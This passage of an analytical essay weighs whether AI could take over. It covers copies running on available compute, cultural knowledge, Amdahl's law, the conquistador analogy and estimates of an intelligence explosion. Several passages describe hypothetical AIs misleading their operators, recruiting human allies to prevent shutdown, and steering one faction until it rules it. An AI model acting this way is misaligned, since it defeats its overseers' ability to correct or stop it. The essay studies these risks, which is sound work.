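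Doing 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP in a year would take about 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP/s, which is also the combined peak speed of all the AI chips sold by January 2026. The table repeats his calculation for real hardware, assuming that data centres average a third of their peak speed.

| Computing available | Copies at 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s each | Copies at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s each |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's training run, spread over a year | 300 million | 30 million |
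| Grok 4's training run, spread over a year | 160,000 | 16,000 |
| The New Carlisle data centre | 5 million | 500,000 |
| All AI chips sold by January 2026 | 100 million | 10 million |

A company that reused only the computing that trained Grok 4 in 2025 could run as many copies as a town has people. With a site like New Carlisle, it could run several times as many copies as the Manhattan Project had workers, even on the less favourable assumption. A copy may also need less computing than Karnofsky supposes. A language model does about two operations per weight for each token, so a hypothetical model that used 100 billion weights and wrote 100 tokens per second would need only 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s. Nobody yet has the AI that Karnofsky assumes, one that can do everything a remote worker can.

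A million copies of such an AI might still be less capable than a million people, because copies of one model share its blind spots, while different people make different mistakes. If one copy fails to solve a problem because of a gap in the model's understanding, the rest will probably fail too.

*Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a response to Karnofsky, doubts that an employer could make good use of so many workers at once. A manager at a commodity trading firm, for example, would have to find work for a million new staff and give them all job descriptions and supervisors. A million drones watching a city might be easier to manage than a thousand office workers, who have to do things in the right order and avoid duplicating one another's work. The post acknowledges that scientific research may split into independent pieces, that firms would have years to adapt, and that stronger AIs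 could supervise weaker ones. AISafety.info, a website about AI risk, expects copies of an AI to coordinate more easily than people because they share the same structure and know that they do.

Rival countries and companies would be another obstacle. The response to Karnofsky assumes that the first developer would have the technology to itself for perhaps six months to two years, after which others would have similar systems and could use them for defence. Karnofsky replies that a balance of power among companies and governments wouldn't help if the AIs on all sides joined forces, because the outcome would depend on the total number and resources of AIs compared with people. That follows if the AIs do join forces, but if they stayed loyal to different owners, any one group of them would have to beat humanity and all the other AIs.

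People could also switch off the servers. Karnofsky thinks AIs would try to prevent this by recruiting human allies to rent property and equipment for them, or by misleading the companies that run them about what they are doing. A small AI population would be easier to shut down than one spread throughout the economy.

### Inherited knowledge

Another objection is that intelligence isn't the main source of human power, however many copies have it. Grace compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in twenty-first-century America. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's advantage comes from knowledge people accumulated over thousands of years and from his connections to a vast number of other people. In Grace's view, human-level intelligence by itself achieves almost nothing: "A piece of rope after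 millions of lifetimes".

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in his 2015 book *The Secret of Our Success* that people surpass other apes mainly because they copy what others have worked out. His is the best-known account of this idea, which the forum essay *Limits to Learning* applies to AI. Romans were no less intelligent than people today, but for many generations they did arithmetic with clumsy numerals and never invented the ones children now learn. European explorers starved in the Arctic, where the Inuit knew how to build igloos and which animals to hunt.

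The essay concludes that no individual, even over many lifetimes, could gather enough experience to become much more intelligent than the surrounding culture. The same would be true of a machine. AlphaGo Zero overtook centuries of human experience at Go within days, but only because it could play against itself as often as needed. No simulator exists for practicing taking over the world, so an AI that tried would have to learn by failing, and people would notice the failures.

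The best reply to the argument from culture is that AI can start with the knowledge people have already accumulated, since language models learn from a large part of what people have written down. Grace guesses that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing this knowledge and at coordinating. She therefore thinks the argument from culture may leave AI in a stronger position than the usual comparison of individual minds does. Some knowledge, such as the skills of factory workers, isn't written down, but an AI could pick up much of it if people let it work alongside them.

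*Limits to Learning* also goes too far in calling the difference in individual intelligence between chimpanzees and people "small to none". Chimpanzees raised in human homes heard speech every day and never learned to talk. Culture matters enormously, but so does having a brain that can absorb it, and a machine that absorbed culture better than any person might achieve more with the same culture.

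The argument from culture is stronger as a warning about scale. Grace observes that someone twice as smart as everyone else who joins a modern economy gets a larger share of the technology that everyone can buy, and adds a little to it, but doesn't get technology that is twice as good. They also depend on their place in society. An AI with no property, legal rights or wages would have trouble turning good ideas into power, and its owner would receive the proceeds of its work.

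Among people, a moderate lead in intelligence seems to bring only moderate rewards. Grace cites estimates that a person with an IQ of 130, higher than about 98 per cent of people, earns $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than the average person. A reader replied that such studies rarely include people with IQs above 130, though many of the highest earners may be in that group. The estimates are still good evidence against expecting much from an AI slightly smarter than its colleagues. But they cover only people, who all think at roughly the same speed and can't copy themselves. This makes them poor evidence about an AI that can do the work of thousands of people.

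### Work that takes time

Trial and error takes time even if every copy of an AI shares its lessons with the others. Suppose that thinking makes up a fraction *f* of a project's duration and that an AI thinks *s* times faster than the people it replaces. If the rest takes as long as before, the whole project speeds up by:

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

Speeding up one part of a task can save no more than the time that part takes, a limit computer engineers call Amdahl's law. If a ten-year project involves four years of thinking and six years of building and testing, an AI that thought 100 times faster would finish in just over six years, making the whole project about 1.7 times faster. A machine at the physical limits of computing could save only another two weeks.

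*Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario* questions whether hundreds of millions of AIs could quickly turn their research into goods that people can buy. It predicts that in much of the economy, a company with an invention would have to refine prototypes, obtain components, run trials, get regulators' approval and find customers, while its competitors lobbied to slow it down.

A smarter planner might need fewer prototypes, or test many of them at once. It could also choose work with almost no physical steps, as Karnofsky's AIs do at first. They trade on financial markets, break into computers and persuade people, and start building robots and weapons only once they have money and allies. They still face human opponents in markets and computer networks, but they don't have to wait six years.

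### People with AI of their own

An AI's human opponents would have AI too. Grace calls human-level ability a moving target because people keep getting better tools. An AI artist would have been much faster than a person in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than a person with an image generator in late 2022.

Grace thinks an AI that acts on its own has three possible advantages over a person who uses AI as a tool. Developers may be unable to build an equivalent tool without it becoming an agent. An agent can also keep the final goal in mind at every step, and it can use its abilities without stopping to operate a tool. She thinks this last advantage matters mostly for short tasks. Someone quick at mental arithmetic may buy cheaper groceries, but won't necessarily make better decisions about large investments, because anyone would take the time to get out a calculator for those.

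A reader objected that if an AI is better than a person, two AIs will beat a person paired with an AI. Amdahl's law supports this objection where speed matters. If a person must still do a tenth of the work, even an infinitely fast AI makes the pair only ten times faster than the person alone. People can keep up by handing over more of the work, but then they become less involved in the decisions, as has already happened in top-level chess.

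Grace points out that an employer who can't verify an AI's goals has a reason to give the job to a person with simpler tools instead, at least if the loss in performance is small. Employers would be less likely to do this as the AI's lead grew, or if a competitor took the risk of using the AI and prospered.

An AI's possible lead over humans depends on how much room there is above the human level, which Grace expects to vary by task. She suggests that forks are about 95 per cent as good as they could ever be, so a machine couldn't make one twice as useful. In contests, there is nearly always room to beat the other side, but both sides can improve. If prosecutors and defence lawyers get equally brilliant AI, trials may turn out much as before. A reader answered that an AI only slightly better at business could outcompete most firms almost at once. Both outcomes are plausible, depending on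 whether everyone gets the better AI at the same time. Grace guesses that there is a lot of room above the human level, but she doesn't consider it obvious.

In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) argue that existing work already answers Grace's objections, or that the objections don't apply to a slightly different version of the argument for AI risk. That is fair for her point about individual intelligence, which does little to counter Karnofsky's scenario of millions of AI copies. It is less convincing for her point about tools, because the outcome then depends on who controls the best AI systems.

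### Small leads that grow

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even small intellectual advantages can compound extremely quickly. Compounding can make up for a very weak start, but only if the advantage produces faster growth. Suppose an AI begins with a thousandth of its opponents' resources, and theirs grow by 3 per cent a year. If the AI's resources double every year, it catches up in about 10 years. If they grow by 10 per cent a year, it takes about 105 years.

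Grace knows of no reason to expect intelligence to win such a race against money, allies and social standing. Power tends to bring more power, which favours whoever starts with more, so a smarter AI would have to gain ground while it still had less power. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* notes that the classic arguments about AI risk rely heavily on the assumption that AIs could take over very easily and in many different ways. An AI with a smaller lead would have to consider what would happen if it failed.

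Yudkowsky and Soares cite the Spanish conquistadors as an example of a small lead being enough. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) gives a fuller version of the argument. Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. Two years later he and his allies captured Tenochtitlán, the Aztec capital of more than 200,000 people. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, and Spain eventually controlled all of it. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand European soldiers, seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, sometimes from enemies who had more cannons than he did.

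Kokotajlo thinks better weapons explain only part of the Europeans' success. If Cortés had given his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them and left, Kokotajlo doubts they would have conquered Mexico. He attributes the rest to skill in strategy and diplomacy, which the Europeans had gained from earlier conquests. He concludes that an AI might take over with technology and cunning that were better than its opponents', "but not that much better".

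Historians dispute that a few Spaniards defeated an empire. Matthew Restall writes in *The three greatest myths of the Fall of Tenochtitlán* (Oxford University Press) that less than 1 per cent of the attackers at the siege were Spanish. Most were Nahuas, like the Aztecs themselves, and many had been subjects of the empire. He traces the idea of an astonishing Spanish feat to veterans promoting themselves and chroniclers promoting Spain. He also says that the fall of the city began the Spanish conquest rather than completing it, and that 26 more years of fighting followed.

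The archaeologist David Carballo argues in *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021) that the Spanish conquest of the Aztecs would have been impossible without native allies. The most important were the Tlaxcaltecs, who had resisted the Aztecs for decades and supplied tens of thousands of warriors, food, shelter and local knowledge. A US history textbook from Macmillan also calls politics decisive, and adds that hundreds of thousands of others helped Cortés simply by not defending the Aztecs. This view is not new. *Heroics of social climbing cowboys* (Times Higher Education, 2004), a review of an earlier book by Restall, complained that other historians had already refuted much of what he attacked.

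These findings weaken the brief version of the argument more than Kokotajlo's, which already includes 80,000 to 200,000 native warriors beside about 1,000 Spaniards at the final siege. In his account, winning allies was the conquistadors' greatest skill, but Carballo describes allies with plans of their own. Mexican empires usually taxed the cities they defeated and left them to govern themselves, so the Tlaxcaltecs had no reason to expect the direct rule that Spain later imposed. They misjudged Spain because they had never seen that kind of empire, not simply because they were less cunning than Cortés.

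Smallpox and starvation also helped the Spaniards by weakening the defenders of Tenochtitlán, and Pizarro arrived during a plague and a civil war. Kokotajlo at first conceded that such conquests might require "times of chaos & disruption", but he withdrew this after reading three long histories. His best evidence is Afonso, who had no plague or civil war to help him. But Afonso wanted ports rather than whole empires, and in 1513 he failed to take Aden, the port near the entrance to the Red Sea.

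Kokotajlo also denies that the conquistadors had many failures for every success. But Pánfilo de Narváez, the commander sent to arrest Cortés in Mexico, led about 300 men into the interior of Florida in 1528, and only four survived. Whether a small force with better weapons won an empire or perished depended largely on whom it met.

*Precedents for the Unprecedented* answers that a superintelligence would have a much larger lead in foresight than Cortés did. If so, the conquest no longer shows that a small lead is enough. It still shows that a side with few people can win if it finds a divided opponent and recruits one part against another. Kokotajlo expects an AI to do the same, by advising one group of people until it effectively rules them. The AI would need people willing to follow its advice, and they could stop following it if they realised in time that they were losing control to the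 AI.

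## How far AI could still improve, and how fast

The physical limits of computing restrict how far AI could eventually surpass people, even if it can outthink them while far below those limits. Davidson and colleagues estimated how far AI is from the limits by adding up the room for improvement in software, chip technology and the number of chips, measured in orders of magnitude of effective compute.

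| Source of improvement | Orders of magnitude | What it would take |
|---|---|---|
| Software | About 12 | AI that learns far more efficiently than people do |
| Chip technology | 2 to 6 | 2 with today's type of chip, 6 close to Landauer's limit |
| Chip production on Earth | About 5 | 300,000 times as much energy for AI chips |
| Solar energy captured in space | About 9 more | Collectors that catch all the light the Sun gives off |

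The upper figure for improvement in chip technology, six orders of magnitude, would bring chips roughly to the limit for conventional computers, though the energy needed for reliability could use up nearly two of those six. A reversible computer could go past that limit.

Energy sets the limit on chip production. Davidson and colleagues estimate that AI chips use between 0.1 and 0.3 per cent of the world's electricity, and that this share could perhaps grow a hundredfold. They add that solar power on Earth could multiply the energy supply by about 3,000. That limit is generous, because even if it applies only to electricity, reaching it would mean covering more than half of the Earth's surface, oceans included, with panels that turn a fifth of the sunlight into power.

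An *intelligence explosion* is a period of very fast progress in which AI improves AI. Davidson and colleagues give totals for three versions:

- **Software only:** about 12 orders of magnitude.
- **Software and chip technology:** about 18.
- **Software, chip technology and chip production:** about 23 with energy captured on Earth, or 32 with all the Sun's energy.

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) illustrates what such numbers might mean with a guess by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt about six orders of magnitude. By his guess, a company that began with 30,000 AIs as good as top experts, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, would end up with 30 million AIs that were much more capable than the experts and thought 120 times as fast as a person. The extra ability would achieve little on tasks where people already come close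 to the task ceiling.

Some parts of the estimate are better supported than others. Astronomers have measured the Sun's output, but the software figure, about half of the total for Earth, comes from a comparison with human learning.

### How the software figure is built

The comparison starts with the roughly 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP that a brain does in 30 years of learning, at Carlsmith's central estimate.

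Davidson and colleagues then assumed that OpenAI would train GPT-6 with 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP, because they expected training compute to grow by the same factor from GPT-4 to GPT-6 as it had from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If each of GPT-6's operations were as useful as one of the brain's, GPT-6 would be 100,000 times less efficient at learning than a person. Since human brains already learn that efficiently, software should be able to improve by at least the same factor.

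Human learning isn't perfect either. Davidson and Houlden list ways to improve on it:

| Possible improvement on human learning | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| More experience for a network of the brain's size | 10 to 100,000 times |
| Spending all the time on relevant material | 3 to 10 times |
| Better material | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
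| Combining the best of the variation among people | 3 to 10 times |
| A better learning algorithm than evolution found | 3 to 30 times |
| Better coordination than language allows | 3 to 10 times |

Multiplying the low figures gives about four orders of magnitude, and multiplying the high ones gives 14. Davidson and Houlden thought 14 was extremely high and suspected that some gains overlapped, so they lowered it to 10. Adding the five orders from the GPT-6 comparison gives a range of 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 12.

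The assumption about GPT-6 now looks much too high. Running at a third of its peak, the New Carlisle data centre would need almost seven years to do 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP. All the AI chips sold by January 2026 would need nearly four months. OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra by September 2026, so the model very probably used far less. Davidson and Houlden assume that the first AI able to fully automate AI research will take 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP to train, which makes it four orders of magnitude less efficient than human learning. They widen this to between two and six because both the training run and the brain's computing are uncertain, which gives a total of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. If 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP were enough, the middle estimate of 12 would fall to 10, because some of the software gains that Davidson and colleagues expected later would already have happened.

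The range in the table's first row is the widest, and it depends on a rule that may not apply to brains. Language models make the best use of a given amount of computing when they train on about 20 tokens per weight. A brain has about 10<sup>14</sup> synapses, but Davidson and Houlden count only a billion pieces of experience in 30 years, or one per second. If this rule applied to brains, the brain would be far too big for the amount it experiences, and a smaller network trained on more data could reach the same performance with about 30,000 times less computing.

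Nobody knows whether brains follow that rule, and one piece of experience per second is a guess. Cannell assumes ten tokens per second for the brain. The better-balanced network would also need much more training data. People may be able to learn a language from so few words because their brains are very large. An AI could therefore make this saving only in subjects with plenty of good training data.

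The 12 orders of magnitude mean that better software could make a large training run as productive as one a trillion times larger. Nobody has ever done a run remotely that large, so nobody knows how capable the resulting AI would be. The figure doesn't mean that developers could train a human-level AI with a trillionth of the computing. A trillionth of 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP is 10<sup>17</sup>, which one Blackwell Ultra chip could do in about 20 seconds. Davidson and Houlden agree that developers can probably shrink a training run by much less than that.

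Recorded gains are much smaller. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the computing needed to match GPT-2 on a basic measure of text prediction fell 700-fold, a little under three orders of magnitude, between 2019 and 2026. At the same pace, a gain of 12 orders of magnitude would take about 30 years.

### Why algorithms have no Landauer's limit

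Physicists can calculate the least heat that erasing a bit must release, whatever the computer's design, but not the fewest operations needed to think as well as a person. To calculate that, someone would first have to define the task exactly, then prove that no program, even one nobody has thought of, could do it with fewer operations.

For a few simple tasks, there are proofs that existing methods are close to the best possible. Sorting a million items by comparing them in pairs takes at least 18.5 million comparisons in the worst case, because fewer yes-or-no answers couldn't distinguish all the orders the items might be in. Merge sort, a standard method, never needs more than 19 million, so it has almost no room to improve.

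Mathematicians know less about multiplying matrices (tables of numbers), which accounts for most of a neural network's computation. The school method for multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices takes a number of steps proportional to *n*<sup>3</sup>. In 1969 Volker Strassen reduced the exponent to 2.81, and others have since reduced it to below 2.4. It can't go below 2, because the program must write down *n*<sup>2</sup> answers, but nobody knows whether it can reach 2.

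Thinking must have some limit too, since a given computer can run only a finite number of different programs, and one of them is the best. Davidson and Houlden also point out that no software could make a basic calculator perform like a top expert. But neither point shows where the limit is, and it could be 12 orders of magnitude away or only three. Some parts of AI software may be close to limits of their own. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of the low-level code that runs calculations on a chip. If that code already uses half the chip's capacity, it can become at most twice as fast.

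### Cannell's case for a slow takeoff

Cannell studied the brain's energy use partly to dispute a forecast, which he attributes to Yudkowsky, that an AI at about the human level would improve itself enough to surpass human civilisation within days or hours. That would take a sudden gain of many orders of magnitude, and Cannell doubts that either hardware or software could supply it.

*Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* argues that the brain is near the efficiency limit for conventional computing. If so, an AI as efficient as the brain has little more to gain from better conventional chips. The paper adds that if brains were a million times less efficient than the limit allows, chips should have overtaken them before chipmakers ran out of ways to shrink circuits. Instead, miniaturisation is nearing its end with the brain still ahead. But on the central estimate of how much computing the brain does,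 today's type of chip could still become 40 times as efficient as a brain.

An AI might instead take over existing chips. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, Cannell calculates that the roughly one million high-end GPUs of 2023 could do about 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP a day. He estimates that training a human-level AI takes between 10<sup>24</sup> and 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and supposes that each further step in ability takes ten times as much. In a week, an AI that controlled all those GPUs might manage three steps if the lower estimate is right, but couldn't finish even one if the higher estimate is right.

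The world has many more chips now. Those sold by January 2026 could do about 2.6 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP a day at their peak, enough for two steps in a week even starting from Cannell's higher figure. However, training Grok 4 took five times Cannell's higher figure, and Grok 4 didn't match people in every respect, so the first step may also start from more computation than he assumed.

Cannell thinks it unlikely that a vastly better software design for intelligence remains to be found. His evidence is that nervous systems evolved over half a billion years and reached similar designs in separate lineages, and that AI researchers then arrived at much the same design, large neural networks that learn from experience. He compares this to video games, where programmers soon learn to get the most out of each new machine, and even a very clever engineer is unlikely to get a modern game engine running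 on an old Atari console.

Evolution has repeatedly produced neural networks, which is good evidence that they suit animals. It is weaker evidence about what suits machines, because animal brains are limited to slow signals and to synapses that adjust only to what happens nearby. An artificial network can use the same weights in many places and adjust all of them at once.

One reader of Cannell's first post replied that a superintelligence could build "a brain the size of a factory" and make up for any inefficiency with more power. The reader's estimate of 10 to 30 orders of magnitude of possible improvement is too high. A one-gigawatt power station produces eight orders of magnitude more power than a 10-watt brain uses, and the whole Sun produces only about 25 orders of magnitude more. Still, eight would be a very large advantage. Another reader recalled a comparison with flight, in which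 birds may use fewer calories per mile than a jet, but the jet is faster and carries more.

Engineers can also redesign the hardware. Cannell expects that closing the gap with the brain will take *neuromorphic* chips, which imitate the brain more directly. A company can install better software on the chips it already has, without new physics or factories.

These replies are right that an efficient brain doesn't stop AI from going far beyond people, but Cannell doesn't claim otherwise. He expects AI to take over most of the better-paid intellectual work. His claim is about speed, and building factories is slow. If the number of AI chips kept growing 3.3-fold a year, a rate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the five orders of magnitude available on Earth would take almost ten years. AI could help speed up construction. *The industrial explosion* describes how it might first make human workers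 more productive by directing them, and how robots would have to take over once people could work no more efficiently. But the robots would also take time to build, so a takeoff within weeks would have to come almost entirely from software.

### Why a high ceiling doesn't mean fast progress

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad examines the claim that self-improving AIs will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He argues that its defenders haven't adequately supported their assumptions about growth. Davidson and colleagues' totals don't resolve his objection, because knowing how much AI could improve gives no reason to expect it to improve that much quickly.

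Researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first. In fields from agriculture to semiconductors, they have needed ever more effort to keep progress steady. As a self-improving AI got better, it could do more research, but each new improvement would also take more research to find.

Davidson and Houlden describe this balance with a number *r*, which is how many times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. In their model, AI does all the research, and the time each doubling takes is:

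time for the next doubling = time for the last one × 2<sup>*p*(1/*r* − 1)</sup>

Here *p* is how strongly extra parallel labour speeds up research, with a middle value of 0.3. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

Their middle value for *r* is 1.2, which makes each doubling only about 3 per cent quicker than the last. They also assume that *r* falls steadily to zero at the limit of software. It would drop below 1 a sixth of the way there, and progress would slow down from then on. A more distant limit would let the acceleration last longer, but progress wouldn't accelerate at all if *r* started below 1.

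The value of 1.2 involves a lot of judgement. The best data, from Epoch AI's work on image recognition, gave 1.4. Davidson and Houlden raised this to 4 to include gains in ability and improvements made after training. They then lowered it to 1.2, mainly because the hardware in their scenario doesn't grow and because they expect returns to worsen. Their full range is 0.4 to 3.6, and they put the chance that progress would accelerate at about 60 per cent.

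Experiments also slow research down. Suppose an AI company replaced each researcher with 30 equally capable AIs that think 30 times as fast, giving it 900 times as much labour. The AIs would duplicate some of one another's work and have to share the same computers for experiments. In Davidson and Houlden's simple economic model, software would improve only 15 times as fast. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments already took 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, and final training runs 10 per cent.

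Training a new model can take months, which might also delay each round of improvement. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), from Davidson's research group, argues that better algorithms also shorten training runs and experiments. Davidson and Houlden tested this by assuming that training must take half as long whenever progress becomes twice as fast. This assumption uses some of the software gains to shorten the runs, but it hardly changed their results.

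They estimate a 60 per cent chance that fully automating AI research would fit more than three years of progress into one, and a 20 per cent chance that it would fit in more than ten. They make the cautious assumption that the number of chips stays constant, but they warn that the results depend heavily on guesses, especially their estimate of the distance to the limit.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, uses a ratio like the reproduction number of an epidemic. The ratio is the research productivity that an improvement adds, divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. An improvement's effects grow from one generation of AI to the next if the ratio is above 1, and fade if it is below 1. In his model, progress becomes extremely hard as AI nears the best its current methods allow, so the ratio must eventually fall below 1 unless someone finds better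 methods.

Burtsev also shows that the time needed to build each new generation limits how fast AI can improve. If the ratio is 2 and a generation takes six months, an extra gain can at most double every six months, however much research the company does in the meantime. For a takeoff to happen within days, each generation would have to take far less time to build.

### Measuring the feedback loop

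As Genewein and colleagues note, self-improving AI has no historical precedent on which to base forecasts. Cunningham and colleagues instead try to measure the separate links in the loop. Progress keeps accelerating without any growth in other inputs, such as staff and chips, if:

(return to research) × (extra research from more capable AI) × (extra capability from better algorithms) > 1

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. They set the return to research at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each been roughly tripling every year. They estimate the third factor at 6.5, so the product exceeds 1 only if each extra point on the index raises research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

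Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers reported in a company survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, compounded, so Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI isn't yet speeding up its own development enough to sustain an acceleration, though the effect seems to be getting stronger.

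That conclusion depends on how fast algorithms are improving, and estimates of that rate range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. The table shows what the same formula gives for the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected, with all else unchanged.

| Algorithmic progress per year | What the estimate covers | Research gain needed per index point | Years to gain 12 orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
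| 1.5 times | Initial training of small models | 42% | 68 |
| 2.5 times | Initial training of the largest models | 18% | 30 |
| 3 times | Initial training (2024 estimate) | 15% | 25 |
| 3.5 times | All AI software (2025 estimate) | 13% | 22 |
| 10 times | All AI software (2026 estimate) | 7% | 12 |

With tenfold progress, the threshold falls to 7 per cent, which Anthropic's 9 per cent would exceed. But Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' fourfold figure is very likely too high. In a survey by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Over the same 16 points, that is 2 to 4 per cent per point, below every threshold in the table.

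Both calculations are averages, so the effect of the newest models could be much stronger. On the other hand, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is growing faster than threefold a year, each unit of it brings less progress, and the threshold is higher. In METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), two of the paper's authors call these estimates "very loose" and write that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

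The gap between small and large models in the table also matters for a software-only explosion. If new algorithms mainly help the largest training runs, software may soon stop improving on a fixed stock of chips, and most of the 12 orders of magnitude would require more hardware. However, researchers may have found algorithms that suit large models because they were building large models, and they might look for different algorithms if they had no new chips.

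AI may also speed up only part of the research. It does best on work that a computer can check quickly, such as making a program run faster. Amdahl's law then limits the gain. If two stages of training cost the same and AI made one of them almost free, the total cost would only halve.

### What the developers report

The most direct evidence is self-reported by AI companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes how the company's staff went from writing code by hand to copying short pieces from chatbots, and then to using agents that write and edit whole files. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article by DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic says Claude now writes 80 per cent of its code, up from less than 5 per cent before it previewed its coding agent, Claude Code. Code output per person has risen eightfold.

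Anthropic also compared Claude's decisions in AI research with those of human researchers. Its 2025 models made better decisions than the researchers half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. OpenAI has published an account of how its researchers use coding agents. Willison (2026), a blogger who covers AI, writes that use of these agents grew quickly at OpenAI this year, as it did nearly everywhere else.

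These companies sell the systems they are describing, and most of their figures measure activity rather than progress. Eight times as much code doesn't mean eight times as much progress, especially if agents write longer programs than people would or do less important work. People can also misjudge how much AI helps them, which is a reason to prefer controlled trials. One such trial found that AI made experienced programmers slower, but it tested tools from early 2025, before today's agents existed.

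Forecasters in August 2025 thought a large acceleration possible but unlikely. The median expert in a METR study gave a 20 per cent chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8 per cent. More chips or spending could cause such an acceleration, and Burtsev warns that fast progress alone doesn't prove that AI is driving it. Cunningham and colleagues suggest testing this more directly with a randomised trial that gives some researchers a more capable model than others and measures how much more research they get done.
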